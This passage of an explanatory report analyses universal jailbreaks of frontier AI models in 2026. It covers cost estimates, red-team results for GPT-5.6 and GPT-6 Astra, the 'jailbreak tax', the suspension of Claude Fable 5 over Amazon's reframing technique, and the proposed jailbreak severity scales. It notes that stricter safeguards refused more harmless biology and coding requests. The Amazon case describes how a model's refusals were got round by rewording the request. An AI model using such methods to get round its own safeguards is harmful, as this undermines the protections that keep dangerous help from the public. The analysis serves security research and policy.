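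The logic of such an estimate is simple. If it costs $2 to test each combination and one combination in 29 is universal, an attacker who tries them at random will spend $58 on average. (Both of those inputs are invented, to show how the calculation works.) When a search finds nothing, it can only suggest a minimum. If the average cost of a success is *C*, the chance of finding nothing after spending *B* is about

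*e*^(−*B*/*C*).

This falls to 5% when *B* is three times *C*. Someone who spends $3,000 without success can therefore be 95% confident only that the average cost is above $1,000. The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is likewise a lower bound, and the actual cost of finding a jailbreak this way could be slightly or vastly higher.

The estimates may also be too low because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and a criminal would have to build something like it first. They may be too high because FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks, and its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort to learn from results. For some models, an experienced jailbreaker who did learn from results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If ten times as many combinations work, a random search should cost about a tenth as much.

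FAR.AI argues that the low-effort attacks are preventable, since each belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. It has published a minimum standard based on those defences. The results for the two strongest models support the argument for known attacks, because both were general-purpose products and still resisted the whole set. A model that meets the standard could still be vulnerable to a new technique.

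### Why the GPT-5.6 results don't conflict

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, while FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol at any price it tested. These results don't conflict, because they came from different kinds of search.

| Tester | What the testers could see | How they searched | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Policy wording, monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | Experts developing attacks over several rounds | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round |
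| OpenAI | Its own system | Automated search, over 700,000 processor hours | Best attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, then 0% after fixes |
| FAR.AI | The model's replies | Fixed combinations of known techniques | No universal jailbreak below about $14,000 |

The searches differed most in whether the attacker could adapt. FAR.AI's attacks were static, while UK AISI's experts could work out which protection had caught a failed attempt and design around that protection. The safeguards may have been very good at stopping known ideas and rearrangements of them, but vulnerable to a new idea from someone who understood how the safeguards worked.

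Timing may also have contributed. UK AISI's published results come from rounds before launch, and OpenAI had tried to block the reported jailbreaks by the time the model came out. FAR.AI published its results nearly three weeks after launch. Some of the weaknesses that UK AISI exploited may already have been fixed, though the institute's forecast suggests that others remained.

The $14,000 figure also applies to only one way of searching. FAR.AI wrote in its launch post that an attacker would probably have to spend more than that to find a jailbreak "in this way". If an expert's time costs $200 an hour and the search takes ten hours, the jailbreak costs $2,000. That calculation leaves out the expert's years of training and the inside information, but it shows why $14,000 isn't a minimum for everyone.

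FAR.AI's result is more relevant for judging the danger from people who copy and combine public tricks, while UK AISI's is a better guide to what a patient, well-resourced group might eventually manage. UK AISI's published findings on GPT-5.6 all concern cybersecurity, so they don't show that anyone can break the model's biology safeguards as quickly.

### Automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

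A larger test from June 2026 also suggests that the ability to adapt matters more than the number of tricks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The tool HackAgent generated hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models reviewed every apparent success, and the researchers accepted the majority verdict.

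Both models resisted most attacks. Static obfuscation, which disguises a request by a fixed method, hardly worked. Most successes came from attacks that repeatedly revised the prompt in response to the model's answers, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on about 11% of requests.

Even if all those successes were real, an 11% success rate is far too low for a universal jailbreak. The search also started over for each request, so its successes may have had little in common.

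The panel of judges makes the count more trustworthy than a single judge would. If each judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts and the errors are independent, a majority of the three will wrongly accept only about 0.7%. But language models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The test covers ten categories, and its overall rate could combine strong protection in one with weak protection in another, so it is a poor guide to the domains where Anthropic's classifiers are strictest.

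### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework, so a universal jailbreak for it would be more valuable than one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model with and without its safeguards.

The first test of the model by itself used a fixed set of adversarial prompts that automated attackers wrote. The table gives the share of attacks each model resisted, including GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family that OpenAI released later in the month.

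| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The improvement is partly due to the test, because OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that would get past its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. A fair comparison would also need prompts designed to beat Astra. But half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

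A second test used attackers that could adjust their approach during a conversation. Each attacker was allowed *n* attacks, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This is a stricter and more realistic measure than an average, because an attacker needs only one success. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from the ones OpenAI had used in training.

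The tests with safeguards switched on are closer to what a user would face. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks and tried systematic variations on them. In cybersecurity, none of these led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. When the company searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It introduced countermeasures and is still testing them.

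One measured part of this search took an estimated 200,000 processor hours, compared with 700,000 for the earlier search on GPT-5.6. These totals can't show which model was harder to break, because the 200,000 hours cover only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its automated attackers have become more efficient.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, with feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying technique had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid, leave the model able to do the relevant work, and have more than a very small effect.

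This is better than the result for GPT-5.6, and Astra is probably harder to break. However, OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra includes no result from UK AISI, which beat the previous model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round. Without a comparable attempt by UK AISI, it isn't clear how much longer than "hours" it would take to find a universal jailbreak for Astra.

Stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gave a set of biology requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with safeguards on. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.3% for Astra. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 17.1% got through without a jailbreak, although SecureBio had noted when testing the earlier model that the risk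 varies a good deal among answers that aren't refusals.

### A secret technique for every model

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak that worked on all models but said he was withholding it, so nobody else can check the claim until he shares it. The details can matter a lot. In SecurityWeek's report, Anthropic disputed his earlier announcement about Fable 5, where he may have got past the model's refusals while its classifiers were still running.

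The claim combines universality with transfer. UK AISI's findings make it quite believable that every current model has some universal jailbreak, but not that the same one works on all of them. FAR.AI tried the same attacks on four models. Hundreds worked reliably on the weakest two, but none did on the strongest two. A single technique for every model would have to get past classifiers that several companies built separately, and also keep the models themselves from refusing.

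He could support the claim without publishing the prompt. An independent tester could choose the requests, watch him apply the technique to current models with all their safeguards on, and report the success rate for each domain. The affected companies would need the details to fix the problem, but the public would not.

### Whether jailbroken answers lose quality

A universal jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if it makes the model much worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this loss the "jailbreak tax", in a paper of that name. The loss is hard to measure on real weapons questions, because checking the answers takes expertise and may be dangerous. They therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, on subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then used jailbreaks to make the models answer.

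The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without a jailbreak.

If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right and a jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found a consistent loss of accuracy. In mathematics, where all the jailbreaks overcame the refusals, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy far less than others that overcame refusals about as well, so success rates alone aren't enough to identify the most useful technique.

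The same formula applies to two tests described earlier. Anthropic measured how two disguises affected Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions. OpenAI measured how its best automatically discovered jailbreak affected GPT-5.6 Sol on long cybersecurity tasks, with blocking switched off.

| Model and jailbreak | Score without | Score with | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, first disguise | 74.2% | 49% | 34% |
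| Claude Opus 4, second disguise | 74.2% | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best jailbreak | 83.6% | 83.0% | 0.7% |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't show that the tax has fallen over time. The difference probably comes from the kind of jailbreak. When a disguise makes a model decode fragments or write in metaphors, the model has less capacity left for the question itself. A technique that leaves the task in plain language and changes only whether the model complies doesn't necessarily have that effect. OpenAI also selected the jailbreak with which the model solved the most tasks, as a serious attacker would, and this favours techniques with a low tax.

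The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't count on jailbroken answers being poor.

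## Why breadth raises the stakes, and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

A universal jailbreak that leaves a model's ability intact gives an attacker good answers to many questions for the price of one search. The case for fearing it more than a narrow jailbreak has four premises:

1. An attacker pays to find a technique once and can then reuse it.
2. The person who finds it can pass it on to people who couldn't have found it.
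3. A serious harmful project needs many answers.
4. The same weakness may exist in several companies' models.

Anthropic described a strategy based on this reasoning in June 2026. The strategy was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down the ones that succeed. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government restricted the model over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow.

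### The arithmetic of reuse

Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find, the sum that FAR.AI's attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached without success. Suppose also that a narrow jailbreak costs $500 (an invented figure) and that the attacker needs a new one for each request. Leaving out the small cost of running the model, the totals are:

| Requests | Narrow jailbreaks | One universal jailbreak | Universal, per request |
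|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $14,000 | $1,400 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $14,000 | $140 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $14,000 | $14 |

A ten-step project needs either ten searches for narrow jailbreaks or one search for a universal jailbreak. If every search cost the same, the universal jailbreak would cost a tenth as much. At the prices in the table, it costs more than ten narrow ones and is cheaper only for projects of 29 or more requests. A provider that makes universal jailbreaks expensive but leaves narrow ones cheap has therefore done little to stop a short project.

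The universal jailbreak also requires fewer things to go right. If each narrow search has an independent 80% chance of success, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. If a universal search has the same 80% chance of finding a technique that works on 90% of requests, and the attacker runs a narrow search for any step the technique misses, each step has a 98% chance of working once the attacker has the technique. The whole project then succeeds about 65% of the time.

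Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost per request. If a hundred people each use the $14,000 jailbreak for ten requests, the cost is back to $14 a request, and 99 of them needed no skill at finding jailbreaks. But each use also gives the provider a chance to notice. If each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the technique, the provider has a 63% chance of learning about it within 1,000 requests. The $14 figure assumes that the jailbreak keeps working for all 1,000. Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly so that it could study jailbreaks after they were used.

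A single fix can also end every use of a universal jailbreak, while ten unrelated narrow jailbreaks may need ten fixes. This weakens the argument from reuse, but only partly, because UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs.

The evidence that harmful projects need many answers is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Cisco Talos's logs record one operator's assistant carrying out more than 4,200 actions. For biological weapons, the main evidence is that companies such as Anthropic expect a project to need dozens of queries. That is plausible for laboratory work, where each stage raises new problems, but nobody has published a count from a real case.

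The premise that one jailbreak can work on several companies' models has the weakest support. The "Inception" framing reportedly worked on eight services, but the notice gave no success rates, and none of FAR.AI's attacks worked reliably on the two strongest models it tested. A shared weakness is least likely among the best-defended models, but if one exists it matters a good deal, because an attacker who loses an account with one company can continue with another.

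### When one answer is enough

The argument from reuse is about the effort of getting many answers, so it is weak when a single answer does most of the harm. A narrow jailbreak might get a model to find one unknown, critical flaw in software that runs on millions of machines. The attacker then doesn't need the model to explain anything else, and could sell the flaw to people who already know how to exploit it.

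This objection is sound, and it applies more to hacking than to biology. Someone who gets a written answer about one stage of growing a pathogen still has to complete the other stages, whereas a software flaw can be valuable by itself. Breadth is therefore a good guide to how many people a jailbreak could help and how much it could help them, but not to the worst thing it could produce.

### Weaker models and open weights

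An attacker can also avoid a well-defended model altogether. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", and FAR.AI's prices support this. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, the attacker can spend $58 on it instead of $14,000 on Fable 5. Safeguards still varied between models in November 2026, when Gray Swan found that a single attempt broke Gemini 4 Neon's chemical-weapons safeguards 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

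The slogan holds only for tasks that the most poorly defended model can do. For any given task, an attacker needs to break only whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. If only the two best-defended models can find a certain kind of software flaw, the attacker has to break one of them. Strong safeguards on a leading model therefore protect against misuse of abilities that other models lack, and they stop mattering for a given task once a poorly defended rival can do it too.

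Open-weight models, which people can run without safeguards, limit how long that takes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag.

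The two figures differ in subject and date. Epoch AI published before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which might have narrowed the gap. But Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, so its general scores probably overstate its skill at hacking. On either figure, safeguards on a leading model delay public access to a dangerous ability by months. That delay is much more valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. It also depends on the price of a universal jailbreak, because one that costs a few hundred dollars gives everybody who has the technique early access to that ability.

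### How the government came to restrict Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It differed only in its safeguards from Mythos 5, whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said testers had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from Anthropic's own documentation of the model that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. The two statements are compatible if the institute's technique covered too few requests to count as universal, but CNAS doesn't say how broad the technique was.

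Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also tested the new model. Its researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the government partly by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

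Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official said the two sides had already been talking for hours. After 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without the department's approval, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

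The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed those powers for AI systems the public uses online.

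### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It said it had seen only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also said that recalling products on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the administration's case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* contrasts his account with the company's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails between the consumer model and the full abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks considered a bypass serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and he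 pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one.

Other officials gave similar accounts. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes one as telling Politico that the controls were "a last resort". Another told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On this view, Anthropic's comparison with the rest of the industry was irrelevant, since a bypass of Fable 5 could give access to capabilities no other product had.

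The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about Fable 5. The company was also suing the Pentagon over an earlier dispute, and Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether national security was the real motive. Sacks denied any connection with those disputes. Because officials may have had several motives, the episode is poor evidence of how they weigh a jailbreak on its own.

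### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of what the researchers did. They asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security problems. It refused, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

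Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that the successful request took three ordinary words. Moussouris didn't think it was a bypass, since defenders find flaws, fix them and test the results every day. Anthropic later reported that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is a little less reassuring. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop.

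A user could apply the technique to any piece of code, but it unlocked only the finding and repair of flaws, and nothing like ransomware or the control of a hijacked machine. It was therefore broad in the code it covered but narrow in the tasks it allowed. This does not settle the dispute, because Sacks's argument depends on whether the technique reached abilities that only Mythos had.

Anthropic tested that by giving the same problems to other models. Many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also found the flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker nothing new.

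It is weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers had used known or planted flaws, which tend to be easy to find. A request that gets Fable 5 to repair easy flaws might also get it to repair very obscure ones, and so reveal them. To find out, a tester would have to apply the technique to code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 can't. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test. Officials who didn't know the answer had some reason to be cautious, but that was a much stronger reason to run the test quickly than to cut off every user.

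### The demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass

While the models were offline, press accounts said that officials wanted Anthropic to build guardrails for Fable 5 that no one could get around. Herrera and Nolan mention these accounts and add that many security experts consider such guardrails impossible.

In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the controls. The theorem shows only that at least one working prompt exists, not that any such prompt unlocks a whole domain or that anybody can find one with little effort. A government can't reasonably require that a model have no jailbreaks, but it can require that universal ones take a great deal of work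 to find, and test this by paying people to look for them.

### The new classifier and the lifting of the controls

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, and Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

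In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It said the answers that got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so a different way of asking might succeed more often. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

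Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The reported technique seems to have been blocked, but defenders do seem to have been left with a weaker model. She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries keep working.

The security gained in return is doubtful. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. For the cases in the Amazon report, the classifier therefore only moves the work from one capable model to another. The classifier would be valuable if the technique could also uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but the published tests don't establish whether it can.

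Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. These promises address a failure in June, when officials learned of the finding from an Anthropic customer and had no agreed way to judge it.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

To provide such a way, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale at the beginning of July, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

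- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which it works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work and remains secret gets zero.

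If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which an assessor may raise if, for example, the weakness will take a long time to fix, the jailbreak combines with other known ones, or a single output is bad enough to demand a response by itself. The last reason addresses the objection about narrow jailbreaks because it covers a narrow, unreliable technique that finds one critical flaw.

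Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic gave its highest rating, CJS-4, to a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and its lowest, CJS-0, to help with a database attack that common tutorials already teach.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that a vast amount of software used. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated less severe because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero.

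The same rule makes every rating temporary. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that deserves a high score in June may deserve a much lower one by the new year. The draft leaves open whether a rival model that anybody can jailbreak for $58 counts as an available tool. If it does, one company's poor safeguards make jailbreaks of every other company's models look less severe.

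### Does the scale give breadth the right weight?

Adding the scores looks wrong at first, because danger and breadth ought to multiply. A technique that gives dangerous help with a hundred tasks should be a hundred times as bad as one that gives it with a single task. But on a scale where each step means several times more harm, adding points has the same effect as multiplying the quantities behind them. Suppose each point stands for a factor of three. A technique with 2 points for capability gain and 3 for breadth has a total of 5, and

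3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243.

This reading also explains how the draft treats zeros. A jailbreak that works on one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but it still counts once because 3⁰ is 1. A jailbreak with no capability gain causes no additional harm however many times it is used, so the scoring has to stop there.

Adding the other two axes in the same way causes problems. Suppose all four run from 0 to 4. A public prompt that works on everything and takes no skill, but barely improves on existing tools, scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives expert help with every kind of attack, but takes great skill to use, scores 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. A group with skilled staff would gain far more from the secret technique, and could use it for months before anyone else learned of it. Assessors may use their discretion to raise the technique's rating but not to lower the public prompt's,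 so the scale will tend to exaggerate broad, well-known jailbreaks of little consequence.

Added breadth also matters more at some points than others. If an attack takes ten steps, extending a technique from eight of them to all ten may turn failure into success, while extending it from one to three changes very little. Anthropic recognises that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack, but you can't tell from a count of tasks whether they make up a complete attack.

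Even so, it seems right to put capability gain first and let breadth multiply it. Applying the scale to the Amazon report would have made the disagreement much clearer. The technique would have scored something on breadth because it worked on more than one flaw, and a good deal on discoverability because it needed no rare knowledge. On Anthropic's evidence the capability gain was zero, which makes the technique CJS-0, while on Sacks's view the gain was high, so the total would have been high too. The remaining disagreement would have been about the size of the capability gain, which a laboratory could test within days.

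### Rival schemes and criticism

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but not completely.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the answers? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does the technique cover? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it survive long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
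| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition. CNAS also gives its highest universality score to jailbreaks that work across several domains, while Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the scoring. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, and choose a proportionate response. If officials had done that on 11 June, they would have learned before the deadline that other models could find the same flaws.

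Resilient Cyber bases its criticism on the history of CVSS, the 0-to-10 system for rating software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its scale. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores don't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or how exposed a particular machine is. The US government has since stopped basing its own repair deadlines on CVSS. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique does far less damage when used on a customer-service chatbot than on an agent that controls a company's live systems. The newsletter expects that most organisations won't adjust the score for how they use the model.

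It also objects to companies owning the scale used to assess their own models, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security foundation that is developing a broader system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the objection is still fair. The Fable 5 case illustrates it, because the decisive score would have been the one for capability gain, and the published evidence for that score came from Anthropic.

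The industry has kept control of the work so far. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that the work would include a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that, according to Ferreira, grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's four axes, so breadth is still measured separately.

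### The pause in new releases

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also delayed the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks and said no incident had prompted that delay.

The fact that a universal jailbreak can be reused is a stronger reason to hold back a release than to recall a model over one narrow finding. A general release lets very many people search for a universal jailbreak, and only one of them has to find and share it. If the filters are weak, the company then has to fix jailbreaks as fast as all those people find them. Before release, a company can have testers search while few people have access to the model, and fix what they find with little harm or disruption to anyone.

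The weakest-model objection still applies to a pause by one company. Anthropic's pause keeps a dangerous ability from the public only until a competitor releases a model with the same ability and poorer safeguards, or until open-weight developers catch up. If those developers remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, better filters need to arrive well within that time to protect the most.
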